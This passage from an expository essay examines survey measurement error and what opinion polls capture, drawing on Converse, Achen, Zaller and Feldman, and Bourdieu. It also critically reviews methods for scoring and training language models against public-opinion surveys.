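A researcher who knew the error rate could reverse the calculation:

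p = (reported share − e) / (1 − 2e)

If the reported share is 71%, the corrected share is 80% when e is 0.15, 76% when it is 0.10 and 73% when it is 0.05. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA don't include error rates for their questions, and pollsters can estimate them only by interviewing the same people more than once.

In the example, about 128 people would move from "agree" to "disagree" in a second survey, and another 128 would move in the opposite direction. A quarter of the respondents would have changed their answers, but about 710 people would still say they agree, so a newspaper would report that opinion hadn't changed.

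### Converse, Achen and people who change their answers

Researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed the same group of Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that, on a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

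Converse also noticed that people's answers correlated about as strongly over four years as over two. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation would have been weaker over the longer interval. On a question about whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, he found that the answers fitted a model in which a minority held firm opinions and the rest answered as if at random. Answers to other questions fitted this model less well.

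In 1975, Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews and argued that most people had stable attitudes, which vague questions measured badly. After he corrected for measurement error, people's attitudes in different years were almost perfectly correlated. He also found that erratic answers were only weakly related to education or interest in politics. This is a problem for Converse's explanation, because people without opinions should be most common among those who pay little attention to politics.

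Two interviews aren't enough to settle the dispute. The table compares the earlier example, in which everyone has an opinion but gives the wrong answer 15% of the time, with a public in which 51% have no opinion and guess.

| | Everyone has an opinion, with 15% errors | 51% guess, and the rest never make errors |
|---|---|---|
| True level of agreement | 80% of everyone | 93% of those with an opinion |
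| Reported agreement in each interview | 71% | 71% |
| Same answer in both interviews | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Agreement in a third interview among those who changed their answer | 71% | 50% |

The two publics give identical results until the third interview. In that interview, the people who switched answers between the first two will split evenly if they are guessing, but will lean the same way as everyone else if they have opinions and make errors. Real publics are probably a mixture, with more guessing on obscure subjects.

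Achen's method also used the third interview. In its simplest form, and assuming that the question is equally reliable each time, the calculation uses the correlations r between the answers in each pair of interviews:

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. If answers correlate at 0.45 between successive interviews and 0.41 between the first and third, the reliability is 0.49. Dividing 0.45 by 0.49 gives a correlation of about 0.91 between people's attitudes in successive interviews, so most of the apparent instability would be measurement error.

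This method has a weakness: it counts anything short-lived as error. It treats someone who sincerely favoured a policy for a week after reading a newspaper article the same as someone who ticked the wrong box. Achen showed that a lasting attitude lies behind many answers, but his method can't show that the variation around that attitude is only error, which matters for judging whether people had an opinion for the survey to measure.

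Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder supported Achen's side in 2008 by averaging each person's answers to many questions on the same subject. Random errors partly cancel in such an average, and people's positions on broad subjects such as economic policy turned out to be far more stable than their answers to single questions, and nearly as stable as their attachment to a party. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k similar questions, each with reliability ρ, is

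kρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.4, an average of five questions has a reliability of 0.77 and an average of 20 has 0.93.

This method works well for placing a person on a general scale, but it doesn't correct the survey percentages used as a target for a language model. Random error pulls the human percentage on every lopsided two-answer question towards 50%, and averaging a model's distances from those percentages doesn't remove the bias.

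The 1950s questions were about the politics of the time, but some World Values Survey questions have been put to the same people repeatedly in more recent years. According to Boukes's *World Value Survey*, the Dutch part of the survey includes a group of people interviewed in 2012 and 2020, with a third round in 2026. Three rounds are enough for Achen's kind of calculation, although people may change their minds in the eight and six years between rounds.

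### People's own consistency as a standard for models

If people don't always repeat their answers, it seems unfair to expect a model to predict them perfectly. Joon Sung Park and colleagues took this into account in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, as each person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

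When asked the same questions again, people repeated their original answers about 81% of the time. A model given interviews with them predicted those original answers about 69% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the second figure by the first and reported a normalized accuracy of 0.85. Normalized accuracy was still 0.71 when the model received only demographic traits such as age and sex, so much of its accuracy didn't depend on the interviews.

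A model could in principle predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. Repetition is subject to random errors in both answers, while a model's prediction of the first answer is affected only by the errors in that one. Suppose that all the questions have two options and people make random errors at a single rate e. They will repeat themselves with probability (1 − e)² + e², which equals 0.81 when e is about 0.106. A model that always predicted people's lasting opinions would then match about 89% of their first answers, for a normalized accuracy of 1.10. The real questions often had more options, so these figures are only a guide, but a normalized accuracy of 0.85 doesn't mean that the model is 85% of the way to the best possible result.

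Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a 68-question survey about work in the role of real Lithuanian employees, using details such as each person's age, job and education. They scored the results against the answers of 263 employees on five combined measures, including how closely the answers to each question match and whether the same questions are correlated with each other. The best model scored 0.81, and the real answers of the 100 people whom the models were imitating scored 0.89. Readers could easily mistake the 0.89 for a retest score.

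The researchers scored the 100 people's original answers against those of all 263 employees, including the same 100. The figure falls short of 1 because part of a sample differs from the whole by chance. The 100 people did not take the survey again, so the figure doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Having their answers on both sides of the comparison also inflates the score. When the researchers instead compared 53 employees with the other 210, the score was about 0.83, close to the best model's.

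In October 2026, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė published a follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*, which tested 47 text-generating models with a corrected version of the score. The best model again reached 0.81. They also scored a second sample of 100 real employees, which did worse than the best models. They concluded that, with samples of this size, the score can't rank the best models against real people. The gap between 0.81 and 0.89 is therefore weak evidence that models do worse than people, although the audit's other tests found clear differences between the two. In the first study, for example, a simple classifier could almost always tell a model's answers from a person's.

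The people in both studies also gave their answers in March and April 2020, during Lithuania's first coronavirus lockdown and six years before the models imitated them. Some of the questions ask about attitudes to change at work, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė think the lockdown made these attitudes unusually prominent.

The first study included a real retest of models, not people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 models answer 20 times as each of the same 30 employees. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between respondents and 0 if none does. The median model scored 0.87, and 23 of the 31 scored at least 0.78, a figure for people from earlier published work. Those 23 models were at least as consistent as people usually are, but consistency is easy for a system that receives the same description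 each time and has no changes of mood or new experiences between interviews.

A model can match a survey's percentages even if its simulated people change their answers more or less often than real people do. Consider three simulated panels of 1,000 people, each with 71% agreement in two successive interviews. In the first panel, nobody changes their answer. In the second, about 745 people give the same answer twice, as in the example with 15% errors. In the third, the model draws every answer afresh with a 71% chance of "agree", and about 588 people give the same answer twice. All three would match the survey perfectly in both rounds, but a campaign that used them to estimate how many voters it could persuade would get three very different estimates.

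## Tests of models scored against or trained on survey answers

Researchers who report that a language model matches a survey have usually measured the probabilities the model assigns to a few answer letters, or had it write out percentages. Users instead see full replies to questions they have worded themselves. A match with a survey is evidence of the opinions a model expresses in use only if the model's survey answers carry over to those replies.

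### Models that spread their answers evenly

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau survey on topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. The models ranged from OpenAI's early GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people in 2019.

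They described how evenly a set of answers is spread with normalized entropy. If p(o) is the share of answer o and there are N answers, it is

H = −Σ p(o) × log p(o) / log N

which is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if everyone gives the same answer. With two answers, a 90–10 split gives 0.47 and a 98–2 split gives 0.14. People's answers varied a great deal by this measure. They split almost evenly on sex, but nearly everyone said no when asked about having given birth in the past year. A given model's entropy was about the same on both questions, which suggests that the content of the question had little to do with its answer.

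The letters mattered more. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the answers and calculated

A-bias = P(model picks "A" when the answers are in random order) − 1/N

which is zero for a model that doesn't care about letters. Every model had a substantial bias, and it was strongest in the smaller ones. Simply swapping "male" and "female" could turn GPT-2's simulated population from mostly one sex to mostly the other.

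Averaging a model's answers over many orders removes this bias. After this averaging, the models trained only to predict text spread their answers almost perfectly evenly on every question, whatever their size. Models tuned to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but tuning seemed to bring the answers closer to the census only among the largest models. The answers of all 43 models were still closer to an even spread than to those of the population of the United States or of any state. GPT-4 came closest to people, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only six of the 25 questions.

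The census questions are an odd test of opinion, since a chatbot has no sex or health insurance and spreading its answers evenly across the options may be as reasonable as any other response. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis with the questions in OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and found that the models seemed closest to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers.

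A model can get a higher OpinionQA score against one group than against another without having more in common with the first group's opinions. For example, a model that splits its answers evenly on a question with two options scores 0.95 against a group in which 55% agree and 0.65 against one in which 85% agree.

This makes noisy targets easier to match. In the earlier example of two groups in which 80% truly agree, accidental errors lowered the recorded shares to 77% and 68%. The 50–50 model scores 0.73 against the first group and 0.82 against the second, so the more careless group looks better represented. Guessing by people who have no opinion also raises the model's score, as does combining groups that disagree. In Wu and Bodhwani's case of two equal groups with opposite 80–20 splits, the model scores 0.70 against each group and a perfect 1 against the two combined.

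Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text were closest to people who were poorer, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic, and that they represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the first set of groups have the most evenly spread answers among income, ideological and religious groups, and that the over-65s and the widowed have the least even answers among age and marital-status groups. These differences in evenness can explain the pattern without any reference to the training text. Before the correction for answer order, however, Llama 2's largest chat model and two Llama 3 models tuned to follow instructions didn't fit the pattern on the Pew questions. These three models had used the most computing power in training and were among the most like the chatbots people use, so the explanation may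 be weaker for strong chat models.

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 3.1 write out percentages for the answers to World Values Survey questions, then ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their recorded answers matched. Mongolia came second, level with the United States and other Western countries, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues don't rule out that the model agrees with Mongolians, but Mongolians' recorded answers are spread almost evenly across the options, so an even spread would also match them well. Such rankings should therefore include the score of an even spread for each country beside the model's.

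### Letters, percentages and written replies

A model's written reply may differ from the answer its letter probabilities favor, even if those probabilities carry real information. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch of 66% in the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% in the largest, so better models may largely solve this problem. Refusals explained much, but not all, of the mismatch. The prompt also easily changed which letter was most likely. When it included a sample question whose answer was "C", the largest model's most likely letter was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under an instruction without the sample. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

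These written answers still came from a model that had been told to pick an option. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Röttger and colleagues that format instructions, such as an order to take a clear stance, changed which option a model chose. People who ask a chatbot about abortion don't usually give it such an order, so they may never see the answer it gives when forced to choose.

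Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting a survey answer out of a model. They gave ten models descriptions of real respondents and had them predict individual votes in the United States in 2016 and in Germany in 2017 and 2025, as well as individual answers to seven Pew questions on social change. Some methods used the probability of the first word, some allowed only valid answers, and some let the model write freely and then had it sort its text into the survey's categories.

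The method of getting answers from the models had a large effect. Among the biggest models, first-word probabilities gave poor agreement when the researchers reversed the answers or put letters in front of them (0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was 0.74 when the model had to choose a valid answer and 0.76 when it wrote freely first. Percentages written out by the model generally matched the answers of whole groups best, and they did significantly better than first-word probabilities on three of the four surveys. Longer reasoning before the answer didn't consistently help.

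The 2025 German survey is a useful addition because most of the models' training data predated it. Written percentages kept their advantage there, so that advantage doesn't depend on a model having memorized the result. But the prompts cast the model as a political scientist predicting someone else's vote. The best method for that task can't show what the model would say about politics when it isn't playing a part, and Ahnert and colleagues say clearly that they weren't trying to find out.

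A model can write that a group is divided 45 to 40 and then, when told to answer as a member of that group, pick the less popular side nearly every time. Liu and colleagues compared these two kinds of answer in three models that anyone can download. When the models simulated people from a named country, the answer with the highest written percentage differed from the most likely answer letter on 37% of World Values Survey questions.

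A model's score can depend on whether it is calculated from the percentages the model writes out or from the probabilities it gives the answer letters. Suppose 45% of a group favour a policy, 15% are neutral and 40% are opposed. A model writes out these percentages, but gives the corresponding letters probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%. On OpinionQA's formula, the written percentages score 1 and the letter probabilities score 0.55. Someone who saw only the first score would expect the model to simulate a public much like the real one, but about 90% of answers sampled from the letter probabilities would be opposed.

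In the three models, the written percentages scored between 0.84 and 0.88 on average, and the letter probabilities between 0.77 and 0.80. The written percentages were not much better at identifying a country's most common answer. Their higher scores came from matching the spread of people's answers more closely. The normalized entropy of people's answers averaged 0.77. The written percentages were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, while the letter probabilities were far too concentrated on one or two answers, at 0.17 to 0.51. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but they averaged over many answer orders, which flattens any distribution that depends on the order, and their most even answers came from models without instruction tuning.

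Liu and colleagues propose combining the two:

combined share = w × letter probability + (1 − w) × written percentage

The researchers choose the weight w so that the top answer usually matches the most likely letter without moving far from the written percentages. Across six models and three datasets, the two matched 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for written percentages alone, but the total variation distance from people's answers rose from 28.8% to 33.8%. The weights also worked on questions and datasets not used to choose them. For OLMo, Mongolia fell from second place to tenth.

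The combination is a neater summary of a model, but users never see it. Liu and colleagues call the letter probabilities the model's "behavior" because a model that always picks its most likely next word will print the most probable letter. This is behaviour on a multiple-choice test whose prompt demanded a single character. Their result shows that a high score for written percentages doesn't establish even which letter the same model will pick, so the score is weak evidence of what the model will say in conversation. The score is better evidence that the model can answer someone who asks what Mongolians think.

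### Twelve models on a cultural map

Some researchers place models on the Inglehart–Welzel map of world cultures, which turns answers to ten survey questions into two coordinates, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tried to place twelve models on the map among 88 countries. Nine of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

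They asked each question with 30 different introductions, ten each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, and repeated one of the neutral versions ten times. For each model and question, they then calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation on repetition + variation across introductions) / spread between models

with each part measured as a standard deviation. Refusals ruled out three of the 120 combinations of model and question. Noise exceeded signal in 49 of the other 117, and the median ratio was 0.87. Size was no guarantee of stability. GPT-4o was above 1 on six of the ten questions, while half of GPT-4o mini's ratios were close to zero.

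The "signal" here is the spread between the twelve models, not between countries, which limits what we can conclude from the 49 failures. Suppose countries' averages on a ten-point question run from 2 to 9, while the models' averages all lie close to 8.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A model whose answers vary by 0.5 has a ratio of 1.7 and fails, even though almost any of its answers would put it near the permissive end of the countries. A high ratio means that one answer isn't enough to reliably distinguish this model from the others, but it could still be enough to show whether the model is closer to Sweden or Egypt. The ratio also changes if researchers add an unusual model to the set.

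The test is also strict in other ways. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two kinds of noise together, which they acknowledge gives an upper limit. They also measure the variation of single answers, while the positions on their map are averages over ten introductions. If the introductions had independent effects, the average would vary only about a third as much as a single answer.

The effect of tone is the more worrying result because averaging doesn't remove it. Changing the tone from neutral moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, which Nguyen and Ahmad compare with the distances between countries. One of Alibaba's Qwen models moved by at most 0.11. Chatbot developers choose the tone of their hidden instructions, so the same model could seem to belong to different cultures in two products. All ten models that could be placed were in the self-expression half of the map under the neutral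 tone, as earlier work on OpenAI's models had found. That broad result looks fairly safe, but claims about which country a model is nearest to look unreliable.

The study could not assign a position to the two remaining models because they refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1 would not rate the acceptability of homosexuality or abortion under any introduction, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, would not answer on national pride. Both might still discuss these subjects at length with a user. The study was entirely in English and accepted only a number or a category as an answer, so it shows that survey answers change with the tone, but not whether the views a model expresses in conversation also change.

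### Training on survey answers

Instead of measuring a mismatch, developers can train it away. Suh and colleagues built SubPOP for this purpose in 2025. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, describe it as 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, with the answer shares of 22 groups. Training shows a model a question and the name of a group, and adjusts its letter probabilities m(o) to reduce their divergence from the group's shares p(o):

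divergence = Σ p(o) × log(p(o) / m(o))

This is zero when the two distributions are the same. Krsteski and colleagues say the training had been shown to work for surveys and groups it hadn't included.

In their own test, training on SubPOP didn't help much. They described individual members of Pew's panel to several models, numbered the answer options, and used the simulated answers to estimate the average answer to two questions. On whether people live better than their parents did at the same age, the estimate with SubPOP training was off by 44.8%. On how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions, it was off by 33.1%. Models without the training, given the same people's traits, were off by 47.5% and 31.2%. Spreading the answers evenly over the options would have given errors of only about 11% and 30%.

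Two questions are too few to reject the method, and the test differed from the training, in which the model learned to predict the whole distribution of answers for one group at a time. The first question was also scored oddly. Its options run from "Much better" (1) to "Much worse" (5), followed by "Not sure" (6), so "Not sure" counts as a worse answer than "Much worse". A model that often chose "Not sure" would get a very wrong average. Krsteski and colleagues also trained models on the same people's answers to earlier waves and tested them on the new questions in the next wave. The models' estimates were off by 34.3% and 62.7%.

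Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, studied what else changes when a model learns from survey answers. They trained six models on the World Values Survey answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries, then had them answer as 80 other people from each country. They measured alignment as the average similarity between the model's answer and the real person's, with partial credit for a neighbouring option. Training raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

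They also measured diversity, which is how much the answers of two people from different countries differ on average. Real people scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and less than 11 afterwards. One version of Google's Gemma 2 fell to 0.5, which means that nearly all the people it simulated gave the same answer to each question. Real people chose an average of 3.61 different options per question, while the trained models chose close to one.

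Part of the gap between models and people comes from the measure. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. Two people picked from different countries will disagree 48% of the time, even though the countries are identical. A model that knows only someone's country should answer yes for both, so its diversity will be zero. The figure of 37.9 therefore includes differences between individuals that no description of them could predict. The fall from the untrained models' scores is harder to dismiss. It happened because the researchers trained and scored the models on one person and one answer at a time, which rewards giving the most likely answer for each person. Accuracy was a misleading measure for filling in missing answers for the same reason. SubPOP avoids this by training on the share of people who chose each answer, so Zhang and colleagues'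 result doesn't show that every kind of training with survey data reduces diversity.

### Corrections from a few human answers

Correcting a model's numbers takes fewer resources than changing the model. Kambhatla and colleagues fitted a rule that converts the share a model gives each answer into one closer to the human share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. On held-out questions from the same three surveys, the rule raised the score in 94.8% of settings, by 16.3 points on average. One to ten examples were usually enough to fit it.

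The scores suggest that the rule sometimes ignored the model's answers. For the World Values Survey questions, there were 15 combinations of a main model and a way of getting percentages from it without naming a group. Nine of these scored between 46.5% and 75.3% before the correction, and all nine scored exactly 80.3% after it. Four different models are very unlikely to reach the same score if their answers still affect it. A rule that returns the same share whatever the model's answer would produce this result, because rescaling equal shares gives an even spread over the options. If so, 80.3% is the score of an even spread on these questions, and the correction discarded the models' answers. This would also explain why so few examples were needed. Scoring an even spread on the held-out questions would show whether this explanation is right.

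The rule does not change the model, so users will get the same replies as before. The correction also made some groups' estimates worse. On the survey about science and health, the average score for Central Africa rose from 69.7% to 81.1%, but the score for Northern Europe fell from 86.2% to 84.1%. Kambhatla and colleagues note that the rule may need refitting as opinion changes, which they leave to future work.

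Krsteski and colleagues tested a correction that uses human answers to the very question of interest. They collected a model's predictions for everyone and the real answers of 100 people, and calculated

estimate = λ × average prediction + average of (real answer − λ × prediction) among the 100

Suppose λ is 1 and the model's average prediction is 2.0. The 100 people's answers average 3.1, but the model's predictions for them average 2.1. The estimate is then 2.0 + (3.1 − 2.1) = 3.0. If λ is 0, the estimate is 3.1, the average of the 100 real answers.

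With λ chosen to give the most precise result, the SubPOP-trained models' errors on the two Pew questions fell from 44.8% and 33.1% to 4.1% and 3.1%. Nearly all of this improvement came from the 100 people's answers, which the model's predictions made only about as informative as 102 answers. The largest gain for any method was 14%, on a question about how many calories people eat in a day.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used an even smaller sample. From 74 South Koreans' answers to a May 2020 survey on 36 true and false claims about Covid-19, they tried to reproduce the answers of the other 1,392 respondents. Their best method was a fine-tuned Qwen model with an added component that sorts each respondent into an answer category. It did well at reproducing how people's traits related to their ability to tell true claims from false ones, scoring 0.85 on a scale where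 1 is perfect agreement. A model without fine-tuning, asked about one claim at a time, scored 0.80, so the 74 people's answers added little on this measure.

Individuals were much harder to simulate, with a correlation of at most 0.37 between real and simulated people's ability to tell the claims apart. Nobody took the survey twice, so the highest achievable correlation is unknown. Accuracy also varied between demographic groups. The version that imitated the public best does not answer in words. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to write its answers as text, agreement on the relations between traits and ability was only 0.60.

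### Which kinds of transfer the studies tested

A model that has learned a public's opinions should do well on questions, surveys and dates that its training didn't include. The table shows which of these were tested in the studies of training and correction. A "yes" means that the study ran the test, whether or not the method passed.

| Method | New questions | Another survey | Later date | Conversation |
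|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining letters and percentages (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SubPOP training (Krsteski and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Training on earlier waves (Krsteski and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes, the next wave | No |
| Training on individual answers (Zhang and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |
| Rescaling a model's percentages (Kambhatla and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No |
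| Training on 74 people (Choi and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |

None of these papers tested whether a model that matches a survey, with or without training, expresses the same opinions when a user asks for advice, an explanation or help with an essay. Ahnert and colleagues' comparison came closest because it included free writing, but the model was still predicting a described person's answer to a survey question. SubPOP's training adjusts the model's prediction of the letter that follows a survey question about a named group. It might also change how the model talks about politics to someone who hasn't named a group, but these results don't show that it does.

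To test whether this training carries over to replies to users, researchers could train a model on survey questions about half of a set of topics and collect real users' requests about the other half. People would judge which side, if any, each reply takes, and the researchers would compare the results with those for the same model before training. They would need to count the replies that take no side. Suppose a trained model's letter probabilities match the public's 60–40 split on some policy exactly, but of 1,000 replies to users, 900 explain both positions, 80 favour the policy and 20 oppose it. The model's survey score is a perfect 1, even though most of its replies take no side and the rest split 80–20.

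Such a test would also need human answers in people's own words to compare against, since voters gave very different answers to Pew's 2008 question about their main issue depending on whether they were given a list. Almost all the survey data used to train and score these models are choices from a list.

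## What a survey answer measures, and whether a model should reproduce it

A person who ticks "favour" may be reporting an opinion they have held for years or one they formed a few seconds ago, and both answers count equally in the published percentage. What a model reproduces by matching that percentage therefore depends on how people arrive at their answers. Whether it should match the percentage depends on what the model is for.

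### From question to answer

The psychologist Roger Tourangeau divides answering a survey question into four steps in *Background Papers*, an early 1980s collection he wrote with Bradburn and colleagues. The respondent has to understand the question, recall whatever is relevant, make a judgement and report an answer.

His example is a question about whether you have seen a doctor in the past two weeks. Some people take "the past two weeks" to mean the current calendar week and the one before. Someone who went twice for the same complaint may remember only one visit. Someone who remembers a visit but not its date has to judge whether it falls within the two weeks, and emotionally charged events tend to seem more recent than they were. A person who gets all of this right may still leave out a visit because it was embarrassing.

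A doctor's records could show whether the answer was right, but opinions have no such record. The steps in answering also seem to differ. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) summarizes a later version of them for questions about attitudes. People decide what the issue is, search their minds for relevant thoughts, combine these into an attitude and fit it to one of the listed answers. On this account, people can form the attitude during the interview.

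Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, accepts that the four steps neglect people's motives and the social side of an interview. In 2017, for example, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's first inauguration and at Donald Trump's, and asked some of them which picture had more people in it. About 15% of Trump's voters chose the visibly emptier one, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's. So many people are unlikely to have misjudged the picture. Some of them were probably answering to show support for Trump, and a model that reproduced their answers would be reproducing that support rather than a belief about the crowds.

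### Whether there is an attitude to report

Achen's and Converse's explanations of unstable survey answers imply different targets for a model. If vague questions cause nearly all the inconsistency, as Achen argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), a model should reproduce the distribution of people's settled attitudes, which a survey measures with slight error.

If many people answer at random, as Converse thought, the target should include only those with real opinions on an issue, whom he called its "issue public". He mapped eight of these, and the smallest, on the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, made up less than 20% of the electorate. A target built on his theory would leave out more than four in five respondents on that question, and OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA contain nothing that identifies them.

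Zaller and Feldman find both accounts incomplete. Converse later described attitudes as more or less "crystallized", but nobody could measure crystallization apart from the stable answers it was supposed to explain. In the rival account, "measurement error" makes up half or more of the variation in answers to typical attitude questions, and the account's defenders could not say what that error consisted of.

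In their own theory, people carry around a mixture of considerations, which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue. Someone who thinks of waste at the Pentagon while answering a question about defence spending has called one up. The theory has three axioms:

1. Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues.
2. They answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.
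3. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but recent thoughts have a better chance.

Suppose that 60% of a person's considerations favour a policy, that each is equally likely to come to mind, and that the person goes with the majority of those that do. The person will support the policy 60% of the time if one consideration comes to mind, 65% if three do, and 73% if nine do. So if people think harder before answering, the public's answers will be more lopsided, even though nobody's considerations have changed.

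Zaller and Feldman tested the theory with a 1987 study that interviewed 457 Americans in May and 360 in June about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Half the respondents answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The rest said what each side of the issue brought to mind before they answered.

In May, one teacher strongly favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Both answers seem sincere. Among people who explained their answers afterwards, between 36% and 48% showed some sign of ambivalence, depending on the issue. Among those who had to stop and think before answering, about 75% did.

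The higher figure is probably too high, because the interviewers asked separately about each side of the issue, which encourages people to find something to say for both. The link between thoughts and answers was also stronger for remarks made after answering (a correlation of about 0.70) than for remarks made before (about 0.40). Zaller and Feldman attribute much of this difference to errors in coding the answers, but people may also have been defending a choice they had just made. Contrary to one prediction, making people think more carefully did not clearly make their answers more reliable.

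In a book published the same year, Zaller explained where the considerations come from. People *receive* messages from politicians and the news, *accept* those they don't see as clashing with their values, and, when a pollster calls, *sample* from what they have accepted. So a poll partly measures what the news has been about. In a later reassessment, Zaller writes that this account explains attitudes led by political elites but overlooks some that are less conventional and harder to shape.

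In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) reject both Converse's explanation and Achen's as the main one. They argue that human beings are partly random and that better questions won't change that. In their experiments, people chose between two options, usually imaginary candidates described by a list of traits, then faced the same choice again a few questions later. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% switched. Improving badly written questions made no significant difference in any of four experiments. Reminding people of the same thing before both choices also made no significant difference, though it should have steadied their answers if shifting considerations were the cause.

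In one experiment, participants were told that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, and were asked to vote in four contests on that basis. Voting for A every time is the best strategy, but 45% did something else. In eight experiments of this kind, about half of the participants made choices that no fixed rule for getting the best result would produce.

These results are good evidence that people's choices vary even when they know the odds, but weaker evidence about opinions on abortion or taxes. Participants had no prior views on the invented candidates, and some may have split their votes because four identical contests looked like a puzzle. The reminders also came minutes apart, so considerations that change with the news over several months would hardly have had time to shift. Zaller and Feldman's teacher therefore remains a plausible case.

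### One percentage and two publics

Two hypothetical publics would both split 60 to 40 in a large survey about a policy. In the first, 60% of people are always for the policy and 40% are always against it. In the second, every person has a 60% chance of saying "for" each time a pollster asks. If the survey were repeated, everyone in the first public would give the same answer again, but only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) of people in the second would.

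Most publics must lie somewhere in between. Let μ be the average probability of saying "for" and V the variance of that probability from person to person. If each person's two answers are independent draws, then

share who switch = 2μ(1 − μ) − 2V

In the firm public, V is 0.24, the maximum for a 60–40 split, and nobody switches. In the wavering public, V is zero and 48% switch. If 23% switched, as in Jenke and King's surveys, V would be 0.125, about halfway between the two. A single survey can estimate μ but not V.

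A model that answers "for" 60% of the time matches the overall split in both publics, but what it represents differs between them. People in the firm public never change their answer. Each of the model's answers is like that of one citizen picked at random, but no citizen behaves as the model does, because it will contradict its previous answer in a new conversation 48% of the time. In the wavering public, each person also answers "for" 60% of the time, so the model behaves like each individual as well as like the crowd.

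This affects the argument that a model should express minority views. Of 1,000 people in the firm public, 400 hold a view that a model would never express if it always answered "for". The wavering public has no such minority, because everyone in it leans towards the policy but has doubts. A model that set out the reasons on both sides would reflect their thinking better than one that picked a side at random. Either public could produce the same survey percentages, so we can't tell from the percentages which of these models is more representative.

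### Whether the percentages are public opinion

Some critics of polling accept that the answers may be sincere but deny that adding them up gives public opinion. In *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling* (1948), the American sociologist Herbert Blumer complained that pollsters had never defined what they were studying and ignored how public opinion works in society. As New World Encyclopedia's *Public opinion* summarizes his view, a public consists of the people who are discussing an issue, so it forms when the issue arises and disappears when the issue is resolved. Members of a public take part to very different degrees. A union leader's view on a strike law influences other people and reaches ministers, unlike the view of someone who has never discussed the law, but a poll gives both the same weight. Blumer made an exception for elections, where every ballot counts equally.

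In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu rejects three assumptions that he says every poll makes: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have the same value, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking.

He challenges the assumption that everyone can have an opinion by pointing to people who give no reply. Newspapers that leave these people out treat a poll like an election, but non-replies follow a pattern. In French surveys, women gave no reply more often than men, and the difference grew as the questions became more political. Less educated people also gave no reply more often, especially when a question required knowledge. On moral questions, such as whether parents should punish children, social classes hardly differed in how often they replied.

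Bourdieu's doubts about giving all opinions the same value resemble Blumer's. He sees the state of opinion as a system of forces and tensions, which a percentage represents poorly. He calls the "60% of the French" in a headline an artefact that lets politicians claim the public is on their side.

The part of Bourdieu's argument most relevant to language models is about which questions pollsters choose to ask. He and his colleagues searched the files of French polling institutes and found more than 200 questions about education since the student revolt of May 1968, compared with fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963. Pollsters often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools and very rarely asked whether the curriculum should change. Education had become a problem for the government, and the questions reflected the government's concerns.

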